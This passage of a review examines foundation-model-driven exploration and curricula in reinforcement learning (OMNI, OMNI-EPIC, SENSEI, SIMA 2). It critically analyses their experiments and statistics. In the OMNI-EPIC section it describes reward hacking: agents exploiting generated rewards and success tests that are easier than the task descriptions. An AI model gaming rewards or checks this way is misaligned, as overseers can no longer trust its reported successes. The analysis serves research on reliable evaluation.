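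Intelligent Go-Explore queries the foundation model throughout the search. In a BabyAI task of 250 steps, taken in groups of ten, the model chooses a state 25 times and an action 250 times, and makes up to 250 decisions about which states to keep. Those last decisions take more compute as the archive grows, because each prompt includes the whole archive. Lu and colleagues propose comparing a new state only with the most similar archived ones. As it stands, the method suits short searches, while SENSEI's initial computation is worthwhile over millions of steps.

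A wrong judgement also has different consequences in the two methods. In SENSEI, the reward model can average out isolated labelling errors, but the policy learns to seek out any states that GPT-4 consistently overrates. The uncertainty bonus only partly limits the damage, because an overrated state can still attract the agent until it becomes predictable. In Intelligent Go-Explore, no policy learns to exploit the model's errors. Returning to a useless state wastes about ten steps in BabyAI, and the model can choose a different state next time. Discarding a state that a later discovery depends on is more serious, because the search must then find that state again.

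SENSEI's semantic reward doesn't depend on what the agent has already found, so a picture of an open drawer gets the same score the thousandth time as the first. Only the uncertainty bonus and the moving threshold respond to the agent's experience. The researchers propose a new round of labelling on images from SENSEI's own exploration, which could teach the reward model to distinguish more complex behaviour.

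Intelligent Go-Explore compares each discovery with its archive, so a second room like the first may no longer count as new. This makes it closer to the observer in Hughes and colleagues' definition, although earlier discoveries reach GPT-4 only through its prompt, and the archive contains only the starting state when each new search begins.

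## Choosing which tasks to practise: OMNI

OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness) uses a foundation model to choose which tasks an agent practises. Zhang and colleagues start with a curriculum that favours tasks with high learning progress, then add a language model, which they call a model of interestingness, to pick out the tasks that people would find boring. The agent receives its current task as an input and earns that task's own reward for completing it. A language model also writes the tests of success, but only in the final experiment.

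### How the curriculum measures progress

Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues developed the learning-progress part at OpenAI in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021). Their agent played Minecraft and had to obtain whichever of 107 items the curriculum selected, from dirt to diamond tools.

Many earlier curricula favoured tasks with intermediate success rates, on the grounds that they are neither too easy nor too hard. Kanitscheider and colleagues give an example where this fails. The agent can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. If it starts there 20 per cent of the time, its success rate can't rise above 20 per cent, and the curriculum may keep choosing a task that the agent already does as well as it can. Choosing tasks by the change in success rate avoids this problem, because the change falls to zero when the agent stops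 improving.

OMNI measures the agent's success rate p on each task at intervals and first corrects it for luck. If p_rand is the success rate of a policy that acts at random, the corrected rate is

$$p'=\frac{p-p_{\text{rand}}}{1-p_{\text{rand}}}$$

Suppose random actions complete a task 20 per cent of the time. An agent that also succeeds 20 per cent of the time gets a corrected rate of 0, and one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time gets 0.5.

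A single measurement is noisy, and comparing two of them taken close together would mostly measure the noise. Comparing two taken far apart would miss recent changes. The curriculum therefore keeps two moving averages for every task:

$$p^{\text{fast}}_t=\alpha\,p'_t+(1-\alpha)\,p^{\text{fast}}_{t-1}\qquad\qquad p^{\text{slow}}_t=\alpha\,p^{\text{fast}}_t+(1-\alpha)\,p^{\text{slow}}_{t-1}$$

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old measurements lose their influence. The slow average is an average of the fast one, so it lags. The two averages diverge when the success rate changes and converge once it settles.

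Before taking the difference, the curriculum passes both averages through a function f that gives more weight to changes at low success rates:

$$f(p)=\frac{(1-p_0)\,p}{p+p_0(1-2p)}\qquad\qquad \text{LP}=\big|\,f(p^{\text{fast}})-f(p^{\text{slow}})\,\big|$$

LP is the learning progress, and p₀ is the success rate that f maps to one half. With p₀ = 0.1, learning progress is 0.249 on a task whose slow and fast averages are 2 and 7 per cent, but only 0.006 on one whose averages are 90 and 95 per cent, although the gap is five percentage points in both cases. Kanitscheider and colleagues wanted an agent that could do many tasks, so they valued the first signs of success on a new task more than extra reliability on an old one. The reweighting also helps to offset the delay caused by averaging, because success rates are lowest when the agent is just beginning to learn a task.

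The absolute value makes a falling success rate count as much as a rising one. When Kanitscheider and colleagues counted only improvements, their agent went through cycles of forgetting. For example, when it got better at collecting a sapling, the curriculum sent it to the surface more often. It then improved at other surface items, which led to still more practice there, and it forgot how to obtain items underground. After one or two thousand training updates, the curriculum would detect progress on the underground items and the agent would relearn them. With the absolute value, the curriculum returns to a task as soon as the agent starts to forget it.

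The last step turns learning progress into sampling weights. Kanitscheider and colleagues chose a function that gives 90 per cent of the practice to roughly the top 20 per cent of tasks. The remaining practice helps the agent retain old skills.

In Minecraft, agents that practised obtaining items chosen uniformly at random learned about 70 of the 107 items. An item counted as learned when the success rate exceeded 5 per cent. With the learning-progress curriculum, agents learned 82. Agents in both conditions earned a bonus for collecting any item they couldn't yet obtain reliably. Without the bonus, agents trained with uniform sampling learned only 17. Each figure comes from one run, because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors.

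### Asking a language model what is boring

The Minecraft items were all different because people had designed the game that way. In a larger set of tasks, many may be near-copies, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood. OMNI therefore shows the language model the tasks the agent already does well and asks which of the other tasks people would find interesting.

The prompt describes the environment, the objects in it and how a task is specified. According to Zhang and colleagues' project page, it also states that the goal is for the agent to "learn as many interestingly different skills as possible", and includes a few examples of the judgements the model should make. OMNI queries the model repeatedly until every task has been sorted into interesting or boring. The model's answers depend on the agent's abilities, so a task can become boring once the agent has learned a similar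 one.

If w_i is the weight that learning progress gives to task i, the probability of practising that task is

$$q_i=\frac{w_i\,m_i}{\sum_j w_j\,m_j}\qquad\text{where}\qquad m_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if task } i \text{ is interesting}\\ 0.001 & \text{if task } i \text{ is boring}\end{cases}$$

Suppose three tasks have the invented weights below. The agent has nearly mastered collecting wood, so it makes little progress there, and the language model has marked "collect 2 wood" as boring.

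| Task | Judgement | Weight from learning progress | Probability before | Weight after judgement | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| collect 2 wood | boring | 0.30 | 71% | 0.0003 | 0.2% |
| make stone pickaxe | interesting | 0.10 | 24% | 0.10 | 83% |
| collect wood | interesting | 0.02 | 5% | 0.02 | 17% |

The task with the most learning progress drops from nearly three-quarters of the agent's practice attempts to about one in 400. Most of the difference goes to the pickaxe task.

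OMNI multiplies the two quantities, so a task needs both to receive much practice. If the language model labels an impossible task interesting, the agent makes no progress on it and the curriculum gives it little time. The opposite mistake, labelling a necessary task boring, is harder to correct. The agent will rarely practise that task, even if it could learn it quickly, because the task would need a thousand times the learning progress of an interesting one to be selected as often.

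### Results in Crafter and BabyAI

Zhang and colleagues first tested OMNI in Crafter, the Minecraft-like game that Du and colleagues used for ELLM. They classed 15 of the 1,128 tasks as interesting and 90 as boring. The boring ones included variants that required a larger number of the same thing. The other 1,023 were very hard, to imitate an environment in which most tasks are too difficult for the agent. They then compared uniform sampling, learning progress alone, and OMNI, which used GPT-3 as its model of interestingness.

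| Curriculum | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Other tasks learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 46 |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 | 68 |

The last column is the difference between the two before it. Uniform sampling did badly because about nine in ten of the tasks it drew were very hard, and the agent learned nothing from them. Sampling by learning progress avoided most of these wasted draws and accounts for most of the improvement in the total. Adding GPT-3's judgements raised the total by another 27 tasks, five of them interesting.

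Most of the tasks OMNI's agents learned were boring, even though the curriculum had almost stopped selecting boring tasks. OMNI's agents also learned more of these than agents trained on learning progress alone, probably because skills carry over between tasks. An agent that has learned to find and chop trees, for example, needs little extra practice to collect several pieces of wood. There were six boring tasks for every interesting one, so learning one interesting task could help an agent learn several boring ones.

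In BabyAI, the grid world with written instructions, agents learned one task with uniform sampling, four with learning progress and eight with OMNI. These numbers are small, but the methods ranked in the same order in Crafter, which makes it less likely that the result there comes from some peculiarity of Crafter.

These results are good evidence that a curriculum wastes practice when it treats all learnable tasks as equally worthwhile, and that a language model's labels can reduce this. The total of 82 against 55 is especially persuasive because it includes boring tasks, so OMNI's advantage doesn't come merely from leaving out the tasks its curriculum neglected.

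### Who decided what was boring

The Crafter experiment can't test whether OMNI's choices match human interest, because the experimenters decided which tasks were interesting. They wrote a list of 90 boring tasks and 15 interesting ones, then counted how many of the 15 the agents had learned. But someone building a house in the game might care a great deal about the difference between one piece of wood and ten.

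The examples in the Crafter prompt already mark number variants of mastered tasks as boring, so GPT-3 didn't have to work out this division from its general knowledge of people either. A model could do well by continuing the pattern, even if it had learned nothing about human interest from its training data. Including such examples is a reasonable way to build a working system, since someone has to tell the model what the task descriptions mean. But it undermines the results as evidence for OMNI's central idea, that language models have absorbed human notions of interestingness from what people write.

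Zhang and colleagues also built an oracle by hand to find out how agents would do with a perfect model of interestingness. The oracle follows their own classification of which tasks are interesting. A model that agrees with it has reproduced that classification, but the comparison doesn't test whether other people would classify the tasks the same way. The oracle could also improve only slightly on OMNI's results for the interesting tasks in Crafter, because OMNI's agents had already learned 14 of the 15.

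In a control experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with sentence embeddings, which ELLM uses to match captions with goals. The embeddings did as well as GPT-3 on the number variants, without any instructions about what people enjoy. Recognising that "collect 2 wood" resembles "collect wood" was therefore enough for the main test, and the Crafter gains may come more from removing near-duplicates than from any knowledge of what is worthwhile.

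Two variants of the Crafter experiment made the boring tasks harder to recognise. In one, the boring tasks were compounds of several tasks, such as collecting wood and then stone. In the other, they were the same tasks in different words, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". OMNI again did better than learning progress alone. The embeddings failed on the compounds, which is the best evidence in the Crafter experiments that a language model contributes something beyond text similarity. GPT-3 can use the fact that a compound adds nothing to its parts, which sentence similarity doesn't reliably reveal.

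GPT-3 misjudged some synonymous tasks until the researchers changed the prompt. They could spot the mistake because they knew which tasks were synonyms and what the right answers were. In an open-ended environment, nobody has those answers, so a similar mistake could continue through a whole training run.

Zhang and colleagues describe an interesting task as both novel and worthwhile, but their boring tasks, including the compounds and synonyms, mostly lack novelty. A harder test would include tasks that are new and learnable but pointless, such as arranging stones in patterns nobody would want. A system that only removes duplicates would keep accepting such tasks. To find out whether OMNI rejects them, researchers would need ratings from people who hadn't written the task list.

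### Unlimited tasks in a simulated home

A fixed list of tasks, even a thousand of them, limits what an agent can learn. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried OMNI without a predefined list in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms. GPT-4 proposes tasks that would be interesting given what the agent can already do. For each task, it writes a description and a short program that checks the simulator's state to determine whether the agent has succeeded. The agent can then train on tasks that nobody anticipated, without a person having to write the rewards.

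To take an invented example, GPT-4 might propose putting an apple in the fridge. The program would look up the apple's position in the simulator and give the reward if the apple was inside the fridge. If it only checked that the apple was near the fridge, the agent could earn the reward by dropping the apple on the floor beside it. A bad test like this trains the agent on the wrong reward, whereas a bad judgement from GPT-3 in Crafter could only waste practice.

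Agents learned none of their tasks with uniform sampling, two with learning progress and 13 with OMNI. This comparison is less fair than the one in Crafter for two reasons.

The two baselines drew their tasks at random, whereas GPT-4 could use its knowledge of kitchens and living rooms to propose sensible tasks and could take the agent's abilities into account. Because OMNI differed from the baselines in both how it generated tasks and how it chose among them, the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from judging which tasks were interesting and how much from avoiding tasks that were senseless or too hard. A fairer comparison would have GPT-4 propose feasible tasks without telling it to make them interesting.

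The other difficulty is that Zhang and colleagues tested performance only on tasks that had come up during training, because nobody can test an agent on infinitely many tasks. The counts therefore depend partly on which tasks the methods proposed. A generator that keeps to easy tasks can produce a higher count without producing a more capable agent. Testing all the agents on one set of household tasks, chosen beforehand by people who didn't know which method had trained which agent, would remove this problem.

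The AI2-THOR experiment shows that a language model can propose a task, write a test for it and adapt later proposals to the agent's progress, and that the agent can learn some of the proposed tasks. But 13 tasks are far too few to show that the process would keep producing worthwhile ones. A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), also has the foundation model write the environments as code.

### From interesting tasks to useful ones

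*Syllabus* (Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues, 2024) re-implemented OMNI and the learning-progress curriculum in a separate software library and compared them with the original versions. Such checks matter because most curriculum methods are closely tied to one project's training code, which makes it hard to tell whether a gain comes from the method or from a detail of the code. The paper also tuned several popular curricula and tested them in new environments, including NetHack and the multiplayer game Neural MMO. The methods were far less effective outside the environments they were developed for. This is only an indirect reason for caution about OMNI's results, since the failures mainly concern curricula that choose among randomly generated levels. OMNI chooses among tasks with written descriptions, which give a language model more information to use.

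More recent work has changed the question put to the language model. OMNI's model judges each task by comparing it with those the agent has mastered, which leaves out what learning the task would make possible later. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, argue that this omission matters because practice on one task can improve performance on others or make them learnable for the first time. Even a perfect measure of learning progress on a single task would miss both effects.

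Their language model answers two questions before training begins. It first estimates, for pairs of tasks, how far learning one would help with the other. Their program joins these estimates into a network and follows its paths to calculate a downstream potential D(m) for each task m, which is high if learning m could open the way to important tasks that the agent hasn't solved yet. The main score is then

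$$S(m)=h\big(\text{LP}(m)\big)\,\big[\,w(m)+\alpha\,D(m)\,\big]$$

where h turns learning progress into a priority, w(m) is the importance of the task in its own right, and α sets how much the downstream potential counts. (The method rescales w and D so that they are comparable.) The language model also names tasks whose mastery would suggest that the agent is ready for a harder one. This lets the curriculum try the harder task before the agent has had any success on it, when learning progress is still zero and gives no guidance.

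Pappalardo and colleagues tested the method on 256 goals in Craftax, a larger game in the style of Crafter, with five runs per method. When a single goal mattered and the rest were available for practice, the differences were large:

| Target | Learning progress alone | With the language model's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| reach the dungeon | 2% | 44% |
| have at least 64 wood | 0% | 17% |
| place a furnace | 0% | 79% |

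These are average success rates after about 1.5 billion steps, and individual runs varied a lot. On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, both methods ended at a similar level, but the new method reached it sooner. Agents that practised only the target succeeded at none of the four at the end of training.

When all 256 goals counted equally, the benefit was much smaller. An agent limited to the game's ordinary actions learned a little faster at first but ended at about the same level as with learning progress alone. The advantage lasted only for an agent that could also call its learned behaviours as subroutines. That agent reached an average success rate of 31.3 per cent, compared with 25.5 per cent with learning progress alone. Knowing which tasks help with others is presumably more useful to an agent that can reuse what it has learned.

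Pappalardo and colleagues tested whether the content of the estimates mattered by shuffling the names of the goals in the network of helpful tasks. Some of the benefit remained, but in the shuffled runs that reached the dungeon or placed a furnace, a real prerequisite still had a high value by chance. This suggests that the method can work despite many wrong estimates if a few important ones are right.

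The wood target shows how a judgement about interest, like OMNI's, can discard a useful stepping stone. While the agent still couldn't collect 64 pieces, the new curriculum spent much of its practice on smaller amounts, and moved to the target as those became reliable. These smaller amounts are number variants, which OMNI's Crafter prompt presents as boring. Anyone who wants the agent to collect 64 pieces should want it to practise collecting 32, even if that is dull. The experiment doesn't show that usefulness is the better criterion in general, because people chose its targets and it didn't compare the new curriculum with OMNI.

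In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), a foundation model designs training levels for Craftax. The model's instructions are to create challenges that build on the agent's skills and improve its performance in the original game, and they discourage "sideways" variations that don't help with overall progress. This replaces a vague aim with one that researchers can measure, but it is less ambitious than OMNI because the original game's achievements determine what is worth learning.

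### Doing without the language model

People can supply the same guidance by hand in a game whose rules they know well. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum*, wrote a curriculum for Craftax that uses no language model. Its rules draw on the game's recipes, floors and dependencies between achievements, and it starts some practice from progress the agent has already made. The table gives the average total reward per episode after about two billion training steps. The figures for *Dreaming in Code* are the published ones.

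| Training method | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| No curriculum | 41.91 |
| Hand-written rules | 46.70 |
| *Dreaming in Code*, 80-billion-parameter model | 45.88 |
| *Dreaming in Code*, 235-billion-parameter model | 48.55 |

The hand-written rules roughly matched the smaller language model and fell short of the larger one. Zhu and colleagues used their repeated-trial procedure only on their own agents, so small differences from the published figures mean little. In Craftax, much of what a language model contributes to a curriculum may be knowledge of the game that an expert could write down. The same may be true of OMNI in Crafter, where the experimenters knew every task and so could make an oracle by hand. A foundation model would be more valuable where the tasks are too many or too unfamiliar for anyone to write such rules, and only the AI2-THOR experiment approaches that situation.

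Zhu and colleagues also show that a curriculum can harm performance on some tasks while barely changing the average score. They examined a version of *Dreaming in Code* with a small language model and added restrictions, including a rule that the agent may practise a task only after reaching 30 per cent success on each of its prerequisites. In five skill profiles from the end of the first round of runs, agents succeeded at entering the gnomish mines at most 20 per cent of the time, so they could not directly practise 27 of the game's 67 achievements. Even the best run with the same list of prerequisites reached only 27.8 per cent. The average total reward was 44.6 with the restrictions and 44.5 without them, but agents with the restrictions defeated a gnome warrior in only 2.3 per cent of episodes, compared with 16.7 per cent for agents without them.

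OMNI has no such fixed rule, but dividing a task's weight by a thousand nearly excludes it. If the language model labels a task boring when other tasks depend on it, the agent may never reach those other tasks, and the count of tasks learned could still be high if the agent learns enough easy variants elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues propose using human feedback to improve the model of interestingness. To catch this kind of error, people would have to look at the tasks the curriculum has stopped selecting as well as those it selects.

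## Inventing new environments and screening them: OMNI-EPIC

In OMNI's last experiment, GPT-4 could invent tasks only for a simulator's ready-made rooms. *OMNI-EPIC*, by Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, has foundation models create the environments as well. EPIC stands for "Environments Programmed in Code". For each new task, a language model writes a description and then a Python program that places the objects, moves them, computes the reward and tests for success. Python can express any computation, so the range of possible tasks is unlimited in principle. In the experiments, the programs run in the PyBullet physics simulator, and most use a simulated R2D2 robot that can drive, turn and jump.

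### From the archive to a trained agent

OMNI-EPIC keeps an archive of tasks, each stored as a description and a program. The archive starts with three descriptions that the researchers supply: crossing a bridge with gaps, climbing stairs, and kicking a ball into a goal. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a random task from the archive and retrieves the tasks most similar to it, five that agents have learned and five that they have failed to learn. To measure similarity, it converts each description and program into a vector and compares the vectors, much as ELLM does with captions and goals.
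2. Claude 3 Opus reads the retrieved tasks and describes a new one that should be both learnable and interesting.
3. The same model writes the program. If the program crashes, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to five times. After that, OMNI-EPIC drops the task.
4. GPT-4o compares the new task with the ten most similar tasks in the archive and answers whether it is interesting. If the answer is no, OMNI-EPIC discards the task.
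5. An agent trains on the task for two million steps, which takes about an hour on two graphics processors. It starts from the policy that learned the most similar earlier task.
6. A function in the generated program tests whether the agent has succeeded. If so, the task enters the archive as learned.
7. If not, a language model revises the environment, for instance by changing the reward or simplifying the world, and the agent tries again. A task that the agent still can't learn enters the archive as failed.

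Failed tasks are useful because they show the task generator which skills are still out of reach. Every task has its own specialist policy, so the archive accumulates skills but no single agent has them all. Faldor and colleagues lacked the computing power to train a generalist on the generated tasks.

### Why interestingness is judged twice

The request for an interesting task in step 2 already relies on the model of interestingness that Zhang and colleagues introduced with OMNI. Faldor and colleagues give two reasons for judging interestingness again in step 4. First, the whole archive doesn't fit into a language model's prompt, so the generator works from a small part of it. Second, evaluating a proposal is often easier for a model than producing a good one. They compare the process to research, where someone who gets an idea from a few papers must still search the literature to check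 whether it is new.

The two steps also retrieve different tasks. The generator receives the neighbours of a randomly chosen old task, while the second check uses the neighbours of the new task. Suppose the generator receives several ball-kicking tasks and proposes pushing a ball across a bridge. If the archive already holds such a task among its bridge tasks, the generator's input may not include it, but the second retrieval would probably find it.

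The second check is easy to pass, however, because its prompt counts a task as interesting if it meets any one of five criteria. The task can be novel, creative or surprising, fun to watch, not too easy for the robot, or useful to people, so a pointless task can pass if it is hard enough.

### Crossing a moving bridge with gaps

In one run, a seed task had the robot cross a bridge with gaps. The first task the system added replaced the gaps with segments that moved up and down. After agents learned both tasks, the generator combined them in task 4. Its description specifies two platforms 25 metres apart, joined by six coloured segments with 1-metre gaps between them. Each segment is 3 metres long and rises and falls by a metre, slightly out of step with the next.

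The program puts the robot on the first platform. At every step, the reward is the robot's speed toward the far platform, plus 1 if the robot is above the level of the platforms or minus 1 if it is below. The episode ends if the robot falls. The task passed the second check. The agent started training from the policy for task 1, which could already cross moving segments, and learned to cross the gaps as well.

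According to the description, the agent succeeds when it reaches the far platform, which is 3 metres wide. But the program requires the agent to be within 25 centimetres of the platform's centre, because it uses half the platform's thickness instead of half its width. This mistake only made the test stricter, and the agent still passed.

### Two hundred tasks without an agent

Training is slow, so Faldor and colleagues first ran 200 iterations without training any agents and assumed that agents would learn every task. The generated tasks became very different from the three seed tasks. In one, the robot clears debris from a construction site while avoiding a bulldozer, and in another it sets and clears tables in a busy restaurant. Others formed clusters of variations on a theme, such as fetching an object outdoors, from connected rooms, or from another floor.

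Several of these tasks require the robot to pick things up, which it can't do. The generator's published prompt forbids such tasks. In the construction task, the generated program counts a piece of debris as picked up once the robot touches it. The long run therefore shows how varied the models' proposed tasks can be, but not that an agent could learn them.

To measure diversity, the researchers converted all tasks to vectors, projected these onto a plane, divided the plane into a grid and counted the cells that contained at least one task. They compared the full system with a version that had no archive and with one that had no model of interestingness, in which the generator's prompt no longer asked for interesting tasks and there was no second check. With three runs per method, the full system covered more cells than either, a result the paper reports as significant at p < 0.05. But with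 so few runs, the exact p-value of a test of this kind can't fall below 0.05, even if every run of one method beats every run of the other. The reported value must come from an approximation or from pooling runs, so the size of the gap is better evidence than the p-value.

Cell coverage has the advantage of not relying on a language model to judge what is interesting. But it measures only how much the texts and programs differ, so a varied set of useless tasks would also score well.

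### Shorter runs with trained agents

The researchers also did five shorter runs in which agents trained on the tasks. In the run the paper describes in detail, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the second check rejected one. The generator adapted to failures. After an agent failed to push a box across a moving bridge, later tasks with moving platforms didn't involve pushing anything across them. After another agent failed an obstacle course, the next version had fewer obstacles.

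Three further runs tested parts of the task generator's prompt:

| Version | Tasks learned |
|---|---|
| Full system | 16 |
| No failed tasks in the prompt | 7 |
| Examples chosen at random instead of by similarity | 5 |
| No request for learnable tasks | 0 |

Each row describes a single run, so the exact numbers matter less than the large gaps. Without failed examples, the generator kept proposing tasks similar to those that agents had already failed. In the last row, the altered prompt no longer asked for learnable tasks, but it also asked for rich environments with many different objects and terrains. That request probably made the tasks harder too, so the zero doesn't show the effect of the first change alone.

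Agents also did better when they started from an earlier policy. On 25 generated tasks, their median success rate was 63.2 per cent, compared with 36.8 per cent for agents that started from scratch with the same number of steps, though the confidence intervals overlap (42.1 to 69.5 and 31.6 to 53.7). During a run, this advantage grew while the share of tasks learned fell, which suggests that the later tasks were harder and built on earlier skills.

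Faldor and colleagues measure progress over a run by counting the environments that are neither too easy nor too hard when created and that an agent eventually solves. Their own version of this measure also requires a foundation model to judge each task interesting compared with those already solved. Over five runs per method, the full system scored significantly higher than both the version without an archive and the version without a model of interestingness.

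The extra requirement makes the comparison partly circular, because the full system's tasks have already passed a similar judgement. Every task its agents learned counted as interesting. The full system also led on the older measure, which doesn't depend on a model's judgement of interest. This is better evidence that asking for interesting tasks does more than satisfy a model that judges interest in the same way.

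None of these experiments tests the second check on its own. The version without a model of interestingness omitted both the request in the generator's prompt and the check afterwards, so the gain could come entirely from the request. The detailed run had only one rejection, which suggests that the check had little influence there, though it may matter more once the archive is large.

### Comparison with human judges

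Faldor and colleagues compared automatic and human judgments of task success, but not of interestingness. Fifty participants watched videos of the robot and judged whether it had completed its task. They agreed with the generated success tests 72.7 per cent of the time.

That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the videos showed successes. In the detailed run, the tests judged 16 of 22 tasks successful, so a person who called every attempt a success would also have agreed with them 72.7 per cent of the time. If the videos had a similar mix, the people who watched them agreed with the tests no more often than someone who called every attempt a success without watching. Either way, people disputed more than a quarter of the verdicts that determine whether a task enters the archive as learned.

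The study leaves open whether people would find the tasks interesting. The researchers also built a game in which people steer the robot through generated levels. Asking players to rate the levels would test this directly.

### Programs that don't match their descriptions

The programs from the detailed run contain several success tests that are easier to pass than the descriptions imply:

| Task | Success according to the description | Success according to the program |
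|---|---|---|
| Dodge flying balls | no hit for 60 seconds | no hit for 16 seconds |
| Push a cube into a target zone | the cube is in the zone | the centre of the robot is in the zone |
| Push a box to a wall, climb on it and jump onto the wall | the robot climbs the box and jumps on top of the wall | the robot touches the wall |
| Topple a row of dominoes | the robot starts a chain reaction | at least one domino is moving downwards |

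The crash check in step 3 can't catch these errors because all four programs can run normally. The second check includes the program in its prompt, but it tests whether the task is interesting, not whether the program is correct.

Faldor and colleagues argue that the success test is less open to reward hacking than the reward, since the agent never trains on the test. This protects against an agent that exploits a flaw found only in the reward, but it doesn't help when the same model writes both and makes the same mistake in each. In the cube task, the reward meant to encourage pushing the cube towards the zone measures the robot's own distance from the zone. An agent could leave the cube behind, drive into the zone, collect the reward and pass the test. In the wall task, the robot earns 10 points whenever it makes contact with the wall, so it could keep backing off and bumping into it again.

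A false success also adds the task to the archive as learned, so the generator may build harder tasks on a skill that no agent has. Agents on later tasks may start from a policy that learned to drive into a zone instead of to push.

OMNI-EPIC tested vision-language models as judges of success, using snapshots of the robot taken once a second. In preliminary tests, the models of the time weren't accurate enough. Such a judge could at least notice that the cube hadn't moved, and could assess tasks that are hard to test in code, such as arranging boxes to look like an elephant.

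### Novel compared with what?

OMNI-EPIC judges a task's novelty by comparing it with the ten nearest neighbours retrieved from the archive. This works well for finding near-duplicates but doesn't account for the archive's overall balance. In an archive with 300 bridge tasks, a new bridge could pass as novel because it differs from each of its ten nearest neighbours in the number of segments or the size of the gaps, even though a person who had seen all 300 would be tired of bridges. The similarity measure also covers the programs, which share a lot of routine code for creating boxes and measuring distances, so some of the similarity it detects has nothing to do with the task.

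Faldor and colleagues also acknowledge a risk that the generator could keep cycling through kinds of task that the second check always rejects. Rejected tasks don't enter the archive, so the generator has no record of them and can propose them again. They consider this unlikely because generation is random and the range of environments is wide. But they set the generator's temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses its words, to zero, so most of the variety must come from the random choice of an archived task in step 1. That random choice offers less protection when the archive is small.

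The researchers expect longer prompts to ease both problems by letting a model read more of the archive. They also suggest that partial knowledge may help creativity, as it sometimes does for scientists and artists. If so, it would make sense to give the generator a limited view of the archive and the checker a complete one.

### Screening for difficulty instead of interest

Some later systems generate environments but select them by how well the agent can learn from them. *Dreaming in Code*, by Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (the latter two also wrote OMNI-EPIC with others), has a language model write Craftax levels as programs. New levels only have to run without errors. The system then gives each level a learnability score of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. The score is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time and 0.09 when it succeeds nine times out of ten, so the agent practises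 more on levels it can solve but hasn't mastered.

The score also helps select which old level the model develops next. Candidates are levels that the agent passes at least half the time and whose existing variants, if any, it passes less than a quarter of the time. When Mitsides and colleagues chose these starting levels at random, the average total reward in Craftax fell by only about 2 points, to 46.44, but the success rate for defeating a gnome warrior fell from 14.7 to 0.6 per cent. When they also hid the agent's results and the earlier level from the language model, leaving it with only its general knowledge of what makes a good level, the average reward dropped to 41.12, about the same as without any curriculum (41.59).

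The agent's success on a generated level was hard to measure. Craftax gives many small rewards for simple things such as eating, and an agent may collect these and ignore the level's goal. The level then looks too hard, even though the agent has hardly tried it. Mitsides and colleagues therefore added a bonus for reaching the goal, normally twice the agent's latest average reward in the original game.

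A level decided by a coin toss would act like the noisy television, because its success rate would stay near one half and so keep earning the highest possible score. To address this, Mitsides and colleagues propose adding learning progress to the score.

*RLAnything* (2026) also adjusts environments to balance their difficulty, using critic feedback from both the agent's policy and the reward model. Its tests cover computer use, a text-based household game and programming. Neither system needs a way to judge whether a task is interesting in itself, because people have already chosen the game or benchmark the agent should master. OMNI-EPIC has no such target, so selecting by difficulty alone would let in the endless trivial but learnable tasks that OMNI was meant to exclude. Mitsides and colleagues regard telling useful stepping stones from distracting environments as an open problem even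 when there is a target.

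## One model that sets tasks and scores them: SIMA 2

OMNI-EPIC used generated code to judge whether an agent had succeeded, and found the vision-language models of the time too inaccurate for the job. SIMA 2, an agent for three-dimensional video games that Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, is judged by Gemini, Google's family of foundation models. One Gemini model sets the agent's tasks, another scores a video of each attempt, and the agent, which is itself a Gemini model, trains on the results. A forerunner, *Voyager* (2023), used GPT-4 to propose tasks in Minecraft and check whether its agent had completed them, but that agent acted through a high-level programming interface instead of a keyboard and mouse.

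### Playing from the screen

The SIMA Team (2025) built the *SIMA 2* agent from Gemini Flash-Lite, which is less capable than Gemini Pro but fast enough to play. The agent receives the screen image and an instruction in ordinary language, but has no access to the game's internal state. It outputs text that a program converts into key presses, mouse clicks and mouse movements.

Without special training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed only 3.2 per cent of tasks in automatic tests across ten environments, and Gemini Pro completed 7.0 per cent. The team therefore trained Flash-Lite on recordings of people playing games such as No Man's Sky and Valheim, with instructions matched to the players' actions. It then trained the model further with reinforcement learning, using tasks whose completion a program could verify. Most of these tasks came from people who explored a game from a random starting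 point and suggested what a player could do there.

People have to think of tasks and write tests for every new game. In commercial games, the tests mostly look for text on the screen, so they miss outcomes that the game doesn't display as text. In the self-improvement loop, Gemini sets the tasks and scores the agent's attempts, so the agent can practise in a game for which nobody has prepared tasks or tests.

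### The self-improvement loop

The loop has five steps:

1. The task setter, a Gemini model connected to the running game, gives the agent an instruction that it is likely to be able to carry out from the current state.
2. The agent attempts the task while the system records a video.
3. The reward model, also based on Gemini, scores the video.
4. The attempt and its score go into a bank of experience.
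5. The next version of the agent trains on this bank, and the cycle repeats.

Google DeepMind's blog post announcing the agent, *SIMA 2* (2025), describes this as improvement without human demonstrations or intervention. That is true of the practice itself, but the agent first learned to play from people, and human judgements shaped the reward model.

The paper doesn't specify how training uses the scores. The agent might imitate only the successful attempts, in which case the threshold for success would matter most. Or it might learn more from attempts with higher scores, in which case small errors anywhere on the scale could affect what it learns.

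The task setter can also use the agent's evaluation results to assign more practice on weak skills. These results come from the reward model, so a scoring error can distort the curriculum too. For example, the task setter may keep assigning tool-making if the reward model wrongly fails an agent that is good at it, or assign too little if the reward model wrongly passes an agent that is bad at it. OMNI's main experiments avoided this problem by measuring the agent's progress with the environment's own tests.

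### Scoring a video from 0 to 100

The reward model receives the video, the instruction, and a prompt containing a rubric for assigning a score from 0 to 100. The rubric covers several aspects of performance, including whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The paper doesn't include the full rubric or the weight of each aspect, so it's unclear whether a score of 60 means that the agent completed the task clumsily or something else.

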